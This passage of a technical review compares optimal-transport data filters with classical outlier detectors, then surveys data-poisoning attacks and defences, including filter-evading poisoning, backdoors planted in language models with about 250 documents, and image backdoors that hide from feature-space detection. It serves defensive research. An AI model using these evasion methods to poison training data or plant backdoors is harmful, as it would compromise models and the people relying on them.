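None of the papers on SWAD or Wasserstein Filtering measures how a model trained on filtered data performs on a minority group. The three-group experiment shows that the filter can remove a minority group, but it doesn't include training a model. The effect would be simple to measure with the Montréal data by making one forecast with filtering and one without, then calculating errors separately for event hours and ordinary hours.

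A user who already knows which groups are rare can filter each group separately. The event flag makes this possible in Montréal. The filter compares event hours only with other event hours, so they no longer look strange as a group, and a fault that resembles an ordinary hour may stand out. For example, 260 kWh might be normal in general but implausible when every other event hour is between 120 and 160 kWh. However, a fixed α removes the same share of every group. At 5%, it would remove 8 of 160 event hours even if all of them were correct. Filtering by group also requires the flag to be right, and it doesn't help with rare cases that nobody has labelled.

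Lowering the weight of a suspicious sample is less drastic than removing it. SinkWF and SlicedWF already compute a weight for each sample, and these weights could be used directly in training. Both real minority groups and errors would then keep some influence on the model. The benefit may be small for a large neural network, which can eventually fit even samples with low weights.

Human reviewers can use outside knowledge that the filters lack. SWAD suits human review fairly well because, as Pallage and Lesage-Landry note, the share of votes against a sample can serve as a measure of confidence. A user could automatically remove samples with nearly all the votes against them and send the less certain ones to a person. With 150 comparisons, a vote share of 85% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences in vote share between samples mean little.

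Reviewing the most suspicious 1% of samples by hand can be manageable. Each Montréal substation has about 21,900 hourly readings, so an engineer could check the 219 most suspicious against outage records and the event calendar. In a dataset of ten million samples, 1% would be 100,000, and the reviewer would have to check a random selection or decide on whole clusters at once.

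## Comparison with classical outlier detectors

Most classical outlier detectors are faster than transport filters and have fewer settings, so a transport filter is worth the extra computation only if it finds corrupted samples that they miss. Published comparisons suggest that it can when many bad samples form a tight cluster. On ordinary tabular data, the classical detectors usually do at least as well.

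### Five ways to score a sample

Nearest-neighbour detection scores a sample by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. FEAD resembles this method with a very large k. In the running example of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with k = 1, the 10 scores 7 and every other value scores 1. The choice of k determines how large a cluster of errors the method can find. If 75 errors lie together, each has 74 close neighbours, so k must be at least 75 for the k-th neighbour to lie outside the cluster. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on a newer tree-based detector, notes that the distances can take a lot of computation in high dimensions.

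Local outlier factor (LOF) scores a sample by dividing the average density around its k nearest neighbours by the density around the sample itself, so an ordinary sample scores about 1. It estimates density as the inverse of the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, with a correction for very small distances. For the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 with k = 2, the first four score exactly 1 and the last scores 5.

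LOF is good at detecting local outliers because it compares how isolated a sample is with how isolated its neighbours are. Suppose one group of samples is spaced 0.1 apart and another is spaced 1 apart, and an error lies 0.5 from the edge of the dense group. Nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 ranks the error as less of an outlier than every sample in the sparse group. LOF ranks it as more of an outlier, because only its surroundings are much emptier than its neighbours'.

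An isolation forest cuts the data at random until each sample is alone. Each cut is made on a random feature, at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that anomalies are easier to isolate, so their paths through the random trees are shorter. In the running example, the first cut isolates the 10 with a probability of 0.7. On average, isolating the 10 takes 1.3 cuts, and isolating each of the other samples takes between 2.5 and 3.4. A large cluster of errors is harder to find because one cut may separate it from the clean data, but isolating each error within it takes many more.

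A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the data and flags the samples outside it. The parameter ν limits the share of training samples that can fall outside. The boundary also depends on a kernel, a measure of similarity that usually decreases with distance. If similarity decreases quickly, the boundary can tightly enclose several groups and exclude a lone sample between them, but it can also enclose a dense cluster of errors. A slower decrease makes the boundary smoother, so it excludes mainly global outliers, the samples far from all the others.

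COPOD, short for copula-based outlier detection, computes the share of samples with a value at least as extreme for each feature separately, takes the negative logarithm, and adds up the results. A value in the top 1% of a feature adds 4.6 to the score. COPOD has no settings to tune, but it can't detect a sample that is ordinary in every feature and odd only in combination. Because it uses ranks instead of distances, the 10 in the running example would get the same score if it were 10,000.

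This use of ranks can be a weakness compared with transport. In the earlier example of 300 independent features, an error adds ten standard deviations to one feature. With 7,823 samples, that error raises a COPOD score by about 8, while clean scores have a standard deviation of about 17. Plain distance from the centre separates the faulty sample much more clearly, putting it almost four standard deviations above the typical clean distance.

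### Regression with noise on every sample

The regression experiment that compared FEAD and sSWAD by the errors of a model trained on the filtered data also included isolation forest and LOF. Pallage and Lesage-Landry took the six datasets from the public UCI repository. They cover wine quality, forest fires, solar flares, building energy, concrete strength and the Istanbul stock exchange. The researchers set aside 10% of each dataset for testing and split the rest 70/30 into training and validation sets. After scaling the data, they added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.05 to every feature and label in the training and validation sets.

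The model was a small neural network with at most 25 hidden neurons and no regularization. Pallage and Lesage-Landry ran 100 tuning trials for each filter and tested the one with the lowest validation error. They repeated this with four test sets. On the normalized scale, 0 is the best option on a dataset and 1 is the worst.

| Filter | Mean normalized error |
|---|---|
| FEAD | 0.379 |
| No filter | 0.508 |
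| sSWAD | 0.530 |
| Isolation forest | 0.542 |
| LOF | 0.731 |

FEAD was not the worst option on any of the six datasets, but leaving the data unfiltered gave the lowest error on two of them. Pallage and Lesage-Landry suggest that the small network and its absolute-error loss function may have prevented overfitting without any filter.

The normalization makes these differences hard to interpret. If the errors on a dataset ranged only from 1.00 to 1.01, the best option would still score 0 and the worst 1. With six datasets, moving from best to worst on one dataset changes the mean by 0.17, more than FEAD's lead of 0.13 over no filtering.

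The noise also differs from the corruption these filters are designed to remove, because it affects every sample and so leaves no separate group of bad samples to find. A filter can remove the noisiest samples, but the rest are still noisy. The experiment therefore measures whether trimming unusual samples helps a small network, and gives little evidence about how well the filters remove planted data or readings from broken sensors.

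LOF may have done badly partly because of how the experiment set its threshold. The list of settings to tune includes a threshold for FEAD and sSWAD and an expected share of outliers for isolation forest, but neither for LOF. The setting names in the list are scikit-learn's, and with that library's current defaults, LOF flags every sample that scores above 1.5. Tuning could make the other filters remove almost nothing when filtering didn't help, but for LOF it could change only the neighbourhood and the distance measure.

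### SWAD and FEAD on labelled outliers

In a separate experiment, Pallage and Lesage-Landry tested whether the filters could find known outliers. They ran order-2 SWAD, FEAD, isolation forest and LOF on seven datasets: Lymphography, Ionosphere, Glass, Shuttle, WPBC, Arrhythmia and Pima. The four methods performed similarly on most datasets, but SWAD lagged on Ionosphere and FEAD did poorly on Arrhythmia.

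The precision reported for each method comes from its most accurate run, which was selected using the outlier labels. The results therefore show how well each method can do when tuned with labels that a user with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't have.

Accuracy and precision also measure little about missed outliers. The lymphography data have six outliers among 148 samples, so flagging nothing gives an accuracy of 96%. Correctly flagging one outlier and nothing else raises accuracy to 97% and gives a precision of 100%, even though the filter misses the other five. Recall would have shown these misses, but the experiment's results don't include it.

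SWAD and FEAD were less precise than a one-class support vector machine at detecting local outliers in two-dimensional synthetic datasets. Pallage and Lesage-Landry kept each method's settings fixed across these datasets, so some of the difference may come from the settings they chose.

### Half-circles and circles

Xu and colleagues compared Wasserstein Filtering with COPOD, the spectral filter and deep isolation forest. Deep isolation forest is a version of isolation forest that passes the data through random neural networks before splitting it. They didn't include plain isolation forest, LOF, nearest-neighbour distance or a one-class support vector machine.

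The synthetic tests use the half-circles and concentric circles from earlier sections, with the corrupted cluster either close to or far from the clean data. The table gives the mean AUC-PR over 50 runs; a random detector would score about 0.05 or 0.15.

| Clean data and cluster | Corrupted | COPOD | Deep isolation forest | Spectral filter | SlicedWF | SinkWF | SinkMarg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
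| Half-circles, near | 5% | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Half-circles, near | 15% | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Half-circles, far | 5% | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Half-circles, far | 15% | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Circles, near | 5% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Circles, near | 15% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
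| Circles, far | 5% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Circles, far | 15% | 0.77 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

SinkWF is best or tied for best in seven of the eight tests. Deep isolation forest wins the other by 0.18, a lead that chance doesn't explain. Xu and colleagues give SinkWF a "standard error" of 0.28 in that test, but a score between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error above about 0.07 over 50 runs. The printed figures must be standard deviations, so the lead is about four standard errors.

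Deep isolation forest does well against a far cluster at 5% contamination, but its performance drops sharply at 15%. This would be expected if the larger cluster takes many more cuts to break up. COPOD's performance drops less because the cluster remains at the edge of both features' ranges.

On the circles with a near cluster, deep isolation forest ranks the samples almost exactly backwards. Its AUC-ROC at 15% contamination is 0.05, so reversing the ranking would give 0.95, compared with 0.99 for SinkWF and 0.92 for SinkMarg. The cluster is the densest part of the data, and deep isolation forest scores samples in dense regions as normal. This supports the earlier explanation that smoothing leads SinkWF and SinkMarg to remove dense groups. However, a user wouldn't know in advance whether to reverse the ranking, and a reversed ranking would work very badly for lone outliers.

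All eight tests contain a single tight cluster and no scattered errors, and a joint search handles this kind of corruption best. The missing baselines also matter, because nearest-neighbour distance with k = 100 should rank every member of a far cluster first. Such a cluster has at most 75 members and is at least two units from the clean data, while almost every clean sample has its hundredth neighbour much closer than that. The near clusters are therefore better evidence for Wasserstein Filtering.

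### Fourteen tabular datasets

Xu and colleagues also tested the methods on fourteen datasets from ADBench, a widely used anomaly detection benchmark. The table gives their mean scores, and its last two columns give averages calculated from their individual results. Eight datasets have fewer than 10% outliers and six have at least 12.5%. The SinkMarg averages leave out smtp, one of the eight, because the run didn't finish.

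| Method | AUC-ROC, all | AUC-PR, all | AUC-ROC, under 10% outliers | AUC-ROC, 12.5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep isolation forest | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| COPOD | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| SlicedWF | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| SinkWF | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Spectral filter | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| SinkMarg | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, deep isolation forest has the highest mean on both measures and beats SinkWF on nine of the fourteen datasets by AUC-ROC. These results contradict their conclusion that the experiments demonstrate the "consistent superiority" of their framework over the best existing methods. The abstract describes the detection performance as "competitive", which fits the results better.

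The strongest evidence for SinkWF is that it has the highest AUC-PR on seven datasets, including one tie. Its lead is large on some of these, but it falls far behind other methods elsewhere. On optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, it scores 0.28 and no other method exceeds 0.05. On WBC, a set of breast cancer records, it scores 0.38, while COPOD scores 0.90 and SlicedWF 0.96.

SinkWF's lead on datasets with many outliers, where it looks strongest, comes entirely from vertebral and yeast, on which deep isolation forest does worse than chance. On the other four datasets in this group, deep isolation forest averages 0.80 and SinkWF 0.78.

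The results also don't support Xu and colleagues' claim that SlicedWF gets systematically worse as the number of features grows. It has the highest AUC-ROC of any method on satellite, which has 36 features, but scores only 0.59 on annthyroid, which has six.

Their supplement adds nine time-series datasets but includes no results for classical detectors on them. Up to half of the samples in these datasets count as outliers, so it is often unclear which group is the anomaly. Mean AUC-ROC ranges from 0.52 to 0.61 across the three versions tested.

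### Thirty outliers in 95,000 samples

The transport filters fail most clearly on smtp, the dataset on which SinkMarg ran out of time. Only about thirty samples in smtp, or 0.03%, are outliers. COPOD has an AUC-PR of 0.47 and deep isolation forest 0.39, but SlicedWF scores only 0.01 and SinkWF 0.00. The AUC-ROC scores are 0.90 for COPOD, 0.93 for deep isolation forest, 0.77 for SlicedWF and 0.58 for SinkWF.

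Xu and colleagues explain that the outliers have too little mass, so ordinary variation among the clean samples dominates the transport distance and hides the outliers' effect. COPOD and isolation methods score each sample individually, so detection doesn't depend on the outliers shifting the whole dataset.

This can't be the full explanation, because the exact filter would still remove the thirty samples with the highest transport cost to the rest, however small α is. If the clean data have long tails, it would remove the wrong samples, since many more than thirty of the 95,000 clean samples may lie farther out than the outliers.

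The algorithms also have a numerical problem at this scale. With α at 0.03%, the cap on a sample's weight is only 0.03% above the starting average. In their other tests, Xu and colleagues add random numbers at the start that change a typical weight by about 0.1%. If they used the same starting values here, the penalty acted on about 38% of the samples just because their random starting weights were above the cap. The Sinkhorn approximation would also have to be accurate enough to detect a shift of about 0.0003 times the outliers' distance.

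COPOD or an isolation forest would be a better first choice than an optimal-transport filter for a user with a few bad sensor readings in a large dataset.

### Tuning and the true contamination rate

Xu and colleagues chose most settings by grid search, which tries every combination of listed values. They ran a separate search for each repetition of the synthetic tests, but they don't say in their description of the experiments how they picked the winning combination. If they used the outlier labels to pick it, the scores are too optimistic, especially for methods with more combinations to try. In the benchmark tests, SinkWF had 36 combinations, deep isolation forest 27, SlicedWF 12 and COPOD only one.

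The effect could be large. If 36 settings were equally good and their measured scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.11 too high on average. Scores from real settings are correlated, so the actual overestimate would probably be smaller. COPOD does not benefit from this effect, yet its mean AUC-PR is higher than SinkWF's.

Xu and colleagues also gave the spectral filter and their own algorithms the true α. SinkWF and SlicedWF need α to set their cap, while COPOD and deep isolation forest can rank samples without it. When SinkWF estimates α instead, its gap behind deep isolation forest grows from 0.03 to 0.08 in mean AUC-ROC and from 0.08 to 0.22 in mean AUC-PR.

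Classical detectors also need a threshold before they can remove anything, and a poor default can make them useless. When Nakamura and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine to find digits among images of clothes, it flagged about half of the digits and half of the clothes, which is what the scikit-learn default of ν = 0.5 would produce.

Research on detector selection also often relies on labelled outliers. *Automated Machine Learning for Unsupervised Tabular Tasks* (2025) tests a way of choosing a detector for a new dataset, using 46 datasets from ADBench. It guides the search with AUC-ROC, which requires labelled outliers. Pallage and Lesage-Landry's regression experiment avoids the need for these labels by tuning on prediction error. Anyone with a prediction task can do the same, although this can favour settings that remove rare groups.

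### Independent benchmarks

Nobody appears to have published an independent benchmark that includes SWAD, FEAD or Wasserstein Filtering. Recent benchmarks of the classical detectors still help show how much we can conclude from results on a few datasets.

The ranking of the classical methods changes between datasets. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), nearest-neighbour distance scores 68 out of 100 on annthyroid, ahead of isolation forest at 59 and LOF at 54. On cardio, isolation forest scores 79, nearest-neighbour distance 77 and LOF 70. Both datasets are among the fourteen that Xu and colleagues used, so they could easily have added these detectors to their comparison.

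The differences can be much larger on text. *TAD-Bench* (2025) runs outlier detectors on embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent texts. On one dataset, COPOD scores 0.74 and nearest-neighbour distance scores 0.21, but on another, COPOD scores 0.75 and nearest-neighbour distance scores 0.84.

With swings this large, the 0.03 gap between deep isolation forest and SinkWF over fourteen datasets could easily reverse on a different selection. *MacrOData* (2026) provides thousands of tabular datasets for outlier detection, which would allow a much more reliable comparison.

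### Which method suits which outlier

The table's cluster entries for COPOD, SinkMarg, SinkWF and SlicedWF are based on published tests of those methods, and the one for isolation forest is based on tests of its deep version. Most of the other entries are inferred from each method's scoring rule. A "wide hole" is an empty region inside the clean data, such as the middle of a ring.

| Method | Lone and far away | Local | Tight cluster, far away | Alone in a wide hole | Dense cluster close to clean data |
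|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Yes | Only if clean data are evenly dense | If k is at least the cluster's size | Yes, with a small k | No |
| LOF | Yes | Yes | If k is well above the cluster's size | Yes, with a small k | No |
| Isolation forest | Yes | Weak | At 5%, but not at 15% | Sometimes | Weak at 5% on half-circles, otherwise no |
| One-class support vector machine | Yes | With a narrow kernel | Depends on the kernel and ν | With a narrow kernel | No |
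| COPOD | If extreme in enough features | No | Yes | No | Weak on half-circles, no on circles |
| SWAD and FEAD | Yes | No | If its share is below 1 − p | FEAD and order-1 SWAD only | No |
| SinkMarg | Yes | No | Better at 15% than at 5% | Unlikely | At 15%, but weak at 5% |
| SinkWF | Unreliable if very rare | No | Yes, with the right α | Unlikely | At 15%, but weak at 5% |
| SlicedWF | Unreliable if very rare | No | Yes, with the right α | Unlikely | Partly at 15%, weak at 5% |

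## Why poisoned samples are harder to filter than noise

An attacker can choose where to place poisoned samples to evade a filter, while a broken sensor produces errors that don't depend on the filter. Filters work well against attackers who don't choose their samples this way. Attackers who do can keep their samples at ordinary distances from the clean data, or use so few that the dataset hardly shifts.

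### Attackers who ignore the filter

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, studied attacks on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The attacker searches for the training points that most increase the classifier's error, with no limit on how unusual those points look. Distant points move the boundary more, so the search moves the poisoned points outwards. In an example with two features, a single poisoned point moved the boundary a long way and landed at the edge of the permitted range.

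Such points are easy to catch. Paudice and colleagues fitted one outlier detector to the trusted samples of each class, then removed any training sample that scored above the 99th percentile for its class. In a test with handwritten ones and sevens, adding 20% poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%. All five detectors they tried brought the error down to between 7% and 8%. However, the trusted set had 800 images, as many as the clean training set, and few users have that much trusted data.

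A simpler attack did more damage once the filter was in place. In random label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of some samples and leaves their features alone. These are the errors on Spambase, a set of emails, with 20% poison:

| Attack | Error without a filter | Error with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised points | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Random label flips | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The error without an attack was 11.2%, so the filter removed nearly all the error added by the optimised points but less than half of that added by the label flips. A transport filter that uses only features couldn't detect the flips, because changing a label doesn't change the sample's features.

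### Attackers who plan for the filter

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the harder task of raising the error as much as possible using only points that the defender's filter would keep. They tested five detectors, each set to remove 5% of each class, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked against all of them. With 3% poison, their attacks raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. On Enron, the attacker added about 124 samples to 4,137 clean ones. Each filter removed about 213 samples, more than the attacker had added, but the attack still succeeded.

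The poisoned samples evaded some detectors, including one based on nearest-neighbour distance, because they were close to one another. Koh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, poison at two distinct points, one in each class, can do as much damage to common two-class linear classifiers as poison spread over many points.

Their attacker has advantages that a real one might lack, including access to the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. The results also vary widely between datasets. One of the attacks raised the error on dog and fish images from 1% to 8%, but hardly affected the error on handwritten ones and sevens. The two digits are easy to separate, and earlier theoretical work had shown that simple distance filters protect the digit dataset when there is little poison.

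### How a transport filter might have done

None of the five detectors was a transport filter, but three of them resemble parts of one:

- The first scores a sample by its distance from the centre of its class. A sample's mean squared distance to all the others equals its squared distance from the centre plus a constant, so this ranking should be close to that of the exact leave-one-out score.
- Another projects the samples onto the line between the two class centres and measures distance along it. This works like a single slice in a direction chosen using the labels.
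- The nearest-neighbour detector uses the same kind of distance as FEAD, but with k = 5. FEAD's usual settings correspond to a k of roughly 430 to 1,280 on the poisoned Enron data.

The 124 poisoned samples could easily mask one another from a detector with k = 5, but they are too few to fill FEAD's much larger neighbourhood, so clustering alone wouldn't defeat FEAD here. They would probably still evade it because the limit on their distance from the class centre keeps them no farther out than ordinary samples at the edge of the class.

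None of the five detectors uses a joint search like SinkWF's. Such a search may have the best chance against clustered poison because it can remove a whole cluster at once. But in Xu and colleagues' tests with clusters close to the clean data, SinkWF did much worse at 5% contamination than at 15%, and Koh and colleagues' attacker used only 3%. Xu and colleagues also gave SinkWF the true α, which an attacker would not reveal.

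Filtering by distance is still useful. Koh and colleagues found the class-centre detector essential, because without it an attacker could change the model arbitrarily, whereas the nearest-neighbour detector added little. The mass-times-distance rule helps to explain why. Suppose a share α of the data is poison at a transport distance D from the clean data, with changes of label included in the distance. Suppose also that no model the learner can choose has a loss that changes by more than k per unit of distance. If training finds the model with the lowest loss, then

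$$\text{increase in average loss on clean data}\ \le\ 2k\alpha D.$$

The dual form of W1 implies this limit. For any one model, the average losses on the clean and poisoned data differ by at most kαD. That difference can count twice, once for the model the learner picks and once for the best model on clean data.

A filter that limits D therefore limits the harm, but the limit can be loose. With α = 2.9%, raising the average loss by 0.2 requires a kD of at least 3.4. An attacker can reach that value with poisoned samples at an ordinary distance if the model's loss is sensitive to small changes in the input.

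### Two hundred and fifty documents

The limit covers only the average loss on clean data. A backdoor causes harm on inputs that contain its trigger. Clean data almost never includes such inputs, so a backdoor attack needs far less poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how few poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not.

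Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. Their share of the training set falls as the set grows. The table is based on the assumption that clean documents have the same average length, and its last column shows how far the poison would have to lie from the clean data to stand out as a shift in the whole dataset.

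| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Documents | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7 million | 11 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24 million | 20 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83 million | 37 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155 million | 50 |

The distances come from the mass-times-distance rule. If m of n documents lie a distance D away along some direction, they shift the data by mD/n. The average of n clean documents with standard deviation σ varies by about σ/√n by chance alone. The shift is as large as this variation when

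$$D=\frac{\sqrt n}{m}\,\sigma.$$

If m stays at 250 while the training set grows a hundredfold, the poison must be ten times as far away to be detected. This understates the problem, because full transport distances in many dimensions have a much larger random error than a one-dimensional average. A filter that tests for a shift in the whole distribution therefore gets weaker as the training set grows, while the attack stays about as strong.

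A filter that ranks individual documents doesn't need to detect a shift in the whole dataset, but it does need to rank the 250 poisoned documents above the strangest of 155 million others, which on the web would include broken tables, spam and rare languages. Transport filters failed on the smtp dataset, where the share of outliers was about 200 times higher. Setting α to 1% would let the filter remove poisoned documents that rank lower, but even if it caught all of them, it would remove about 6,200 clean documents for every poisoned one.

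Souly and colleagues left filtering to future work. Their poisoned documents contained long stretches of random tokens, so a simple check of text quality might have caught many of them. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, removing 60% of a fixed set of 250 could have been enough to stop it.

However, an attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents. *TARE* (2026), a paper on backdoor defences, calls filtering a "constant-factor tax" on the attacker. If a filter catches 90% of the poison, the attacker needs ten times as many documents, or 2,500, which is still only 0.0016% of the largest training set. In a different setup, *TARE* found that the effect levelled off at 250 documents and stayed flat up to 5,000.

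Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned samples determined whether the backdoor worked. Raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

### Does the poison survive later training?

The pretraining experiments didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch languages.

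Later results are mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors survived three kinds of clean post-training when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The attack worked better on larger models, and the paper concludes that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poison. But 0.1% is a much larger share than Souly and colleagues used. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, it would be about 620 times their 420,000 poisoned tokens.

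*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether poison in public discussions could make a model favour one entity over another. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, chose the favoured entity 55.3% of the time when trained on clean data. Poison at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens raised this by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, whereas the backdoor results might suggest that more would remain in larger models. A slight preference may be easier to overwrite than a response to a specific trigger.

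The number 250 isn't universal either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far training has progressed. The paper measures damage to performance on clean text rather than the success of a backdoor.

### Matching the features

Image backdoors can be hard to find by distance even when many samples are poisoned. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, 2022) describes a trigger that changes fewer than 1% of an image's pixels, each by a magnitude of 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this trigger moves a 32 × 32 colour image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.02. A white 5 × 5 square on a black background would move it by 8.7. Two ordinary photographs of the same object differ by far more than 0.02, so optimal transport on raw pixels gets almost no signal from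 the trigger.

A filter can instead measure distances between features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image before making its prediction. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that this often exposes poisoned samples. Across many attacks, a network trained on the poisoned data places clean and poisoned samples of the target class in two separate clusters. They argue that this happens because the network has to respond strongly to the trigger to override everything else in the image.

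A joint transport search should do well on such features because one tight cluster lies apart from the rest. Searching each class separately also raises the contamination rate. If an attacker adds 150 poisoned images to one class of a 50,000-image dataset with ten equal classes, those images make up 0.3% of the dataset but 2.9% of that class.

However, attackers can also train the model to hide this separation. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) adds a training penalty based on the sliced-Wasserstein distance between the features of clean and backdoored images, the same kind of distance that SWAD and SlicedWF use. The model learns to respond to the trigger while keeping this distance small.

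They then tried to separate the two groups by clustering the features, and scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one. Across two networks and two image datasets, the index was at least 0.98 for BadNets and at most 0.10 for their own backdoor, which still worked at least 99.7% of the time.

Doan and colleagues compare clean and backdoored features along one direction for each output class instead of along random directions. On MNIST, the distance was larger along their chosen directions than along random ones, so random slices can understate the difference. But ten directions leave most of a 512-dimensional feature space unmeasured, so the features could match along all ten and still differ elsewhere, although the clustering test found little sign of this.

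This attack requires control over training, so it threatens users who download a finished model but not those who filter a dataset and train the model themselves. The poison also isn't always fully hidden. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) reports a Rand index of 0.48 on the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.74 for BadNets on the same network.

Qi and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data could also keep poisoned and clean samples from separating in feature space. Their attack varies the triggers and leaves the correct labels on some of the images that carry them, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone. They report that it evades existing defences based on separate clusters while keeping a high success rate. Features therefore help detect many standard attacks, but an attacker who expects this defence can weaken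 it through the poisoned data alone.

The clusters of poisoned samples appear in the features of a network that has already learned the backdoor. A network trained only on clean data has not been trained to respond to the trigger, so its features may place the poisoned image close to the unaltered one. The defender may therefore have to train a model on the suspect data in order to filter it, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

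### Poison with correct labels

Adding labels to the transport cost, as LAVA does, helps when the attacker has changed them. Paudice and colleagues' detectors already use labels by comparing each sample only with samples from its labeled class. They still missed many flipped labels on Spambase, probably because some normal and spam emails have similar features.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the features slightly and leaves the label correct, so the label term in the transport cost does not help separate the sample from others of its class. LAVA was tested on this kind of attack with frog images, and its ranking was too coarse to isolate the poison. Most pretraining text has no labels, so the label term cannot help there either.

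In datasets of captioned images, the caption can act as a label, and an attacker can make it fit the image. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) uses an ordinary word as the trigger and a target related to it in meaning. The researchers computed feature vectors with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and compared the vectors' directions using cosine distance. The distances for clean and poisoned samples largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them well. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also reports that poisoned samples remained mixed with clean ones even when the filters used aggressive thresholds.

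Poisoned samples that overlap with clean ones in one distance may still be detectable from other features. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter that checks whether the same samples rank as suspicious on several features, caught 98% of the poison on average across 19 attack configurations and removed 5% of the clean samples. The best competing method caught 47% and removed 23%. On one text-guided backdoor, *TraceGuard* caught all the poisoned samples. These results suggest that a transport filter might do better with several kinds of features than with a single cost.

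### Testing against an attacker who knows the filter

Koh and colleagues argue that researchers should test a defence against attacks designed to evade it, since success against simpler attacks can give false confidence. No one appears to have published such a test for a transport filter. Pallage and Lesage-Landry tested SWAD and FEAD on noise and natural outliers. Xu and colleagues placed their corrupted clusters by a fixed procedure, and the published tests of LAVA used attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

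A useful test would let the attacker choose samples based on how the filter scores them, while the defender sets α without knowing the amount of poison. It would measure the trained model's behaviour as well as how well the filter ranks samples, because a filter with a high AUC-ROC can still leave enough poison for a backdoor, and one with a mediocre ranking may limit an attack meant to raise average error.

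Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers an informed attacker, within limits on where the corrupted samples can lie, but it defines success as a small W1 distance between the filtered data and the true distribution. In Souly and colleagues' largest training set, 250 poisoned documents ten standard deviations away would change W1 by only 0.000016 standard deviations. A filter could therefore satisfy the guarantee without removing any of the 250 documents or preventing the backdoor.

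## Transport filters beside other poisoning defences

Many defences against poisoning use more information than a transport filter does. Some examine the features or gradients of a trained model, some depend on a trusted dataset, and others don't try to find the poison. Most tests use labelled images, and several methods that looked strong when they appeared have failed against later attacks.

### A limit on the worst attack

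A year before Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked sanitization, the same three researchers had tried to calculate how much harm could get past it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a defender who removes samples that lie too far from their class centre, either in plain distance or along the line between the two centres, and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker adds εn poisoned samples to n clean ones. For any model θ, they define

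$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where ℓ is the loss and F is the set of points the filter would keep. The second term puts all the poison at the permitted point where the model does worst. An algorithm then searches for the model with the lowest U, and that value is an approximate upper limit on the loss after any attack. For example, if the average clean loss is 0.03, the worst permitted loss is 2 and ε is 3%, the limit is 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09.

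The limit is approximate because it assumes that test data resemble the training data and that the filter removes few important clean samples. Calculating it also requires the clean data, so researchers can use it to assess a filter's design but not to certify a dataset that may already be poisoned.

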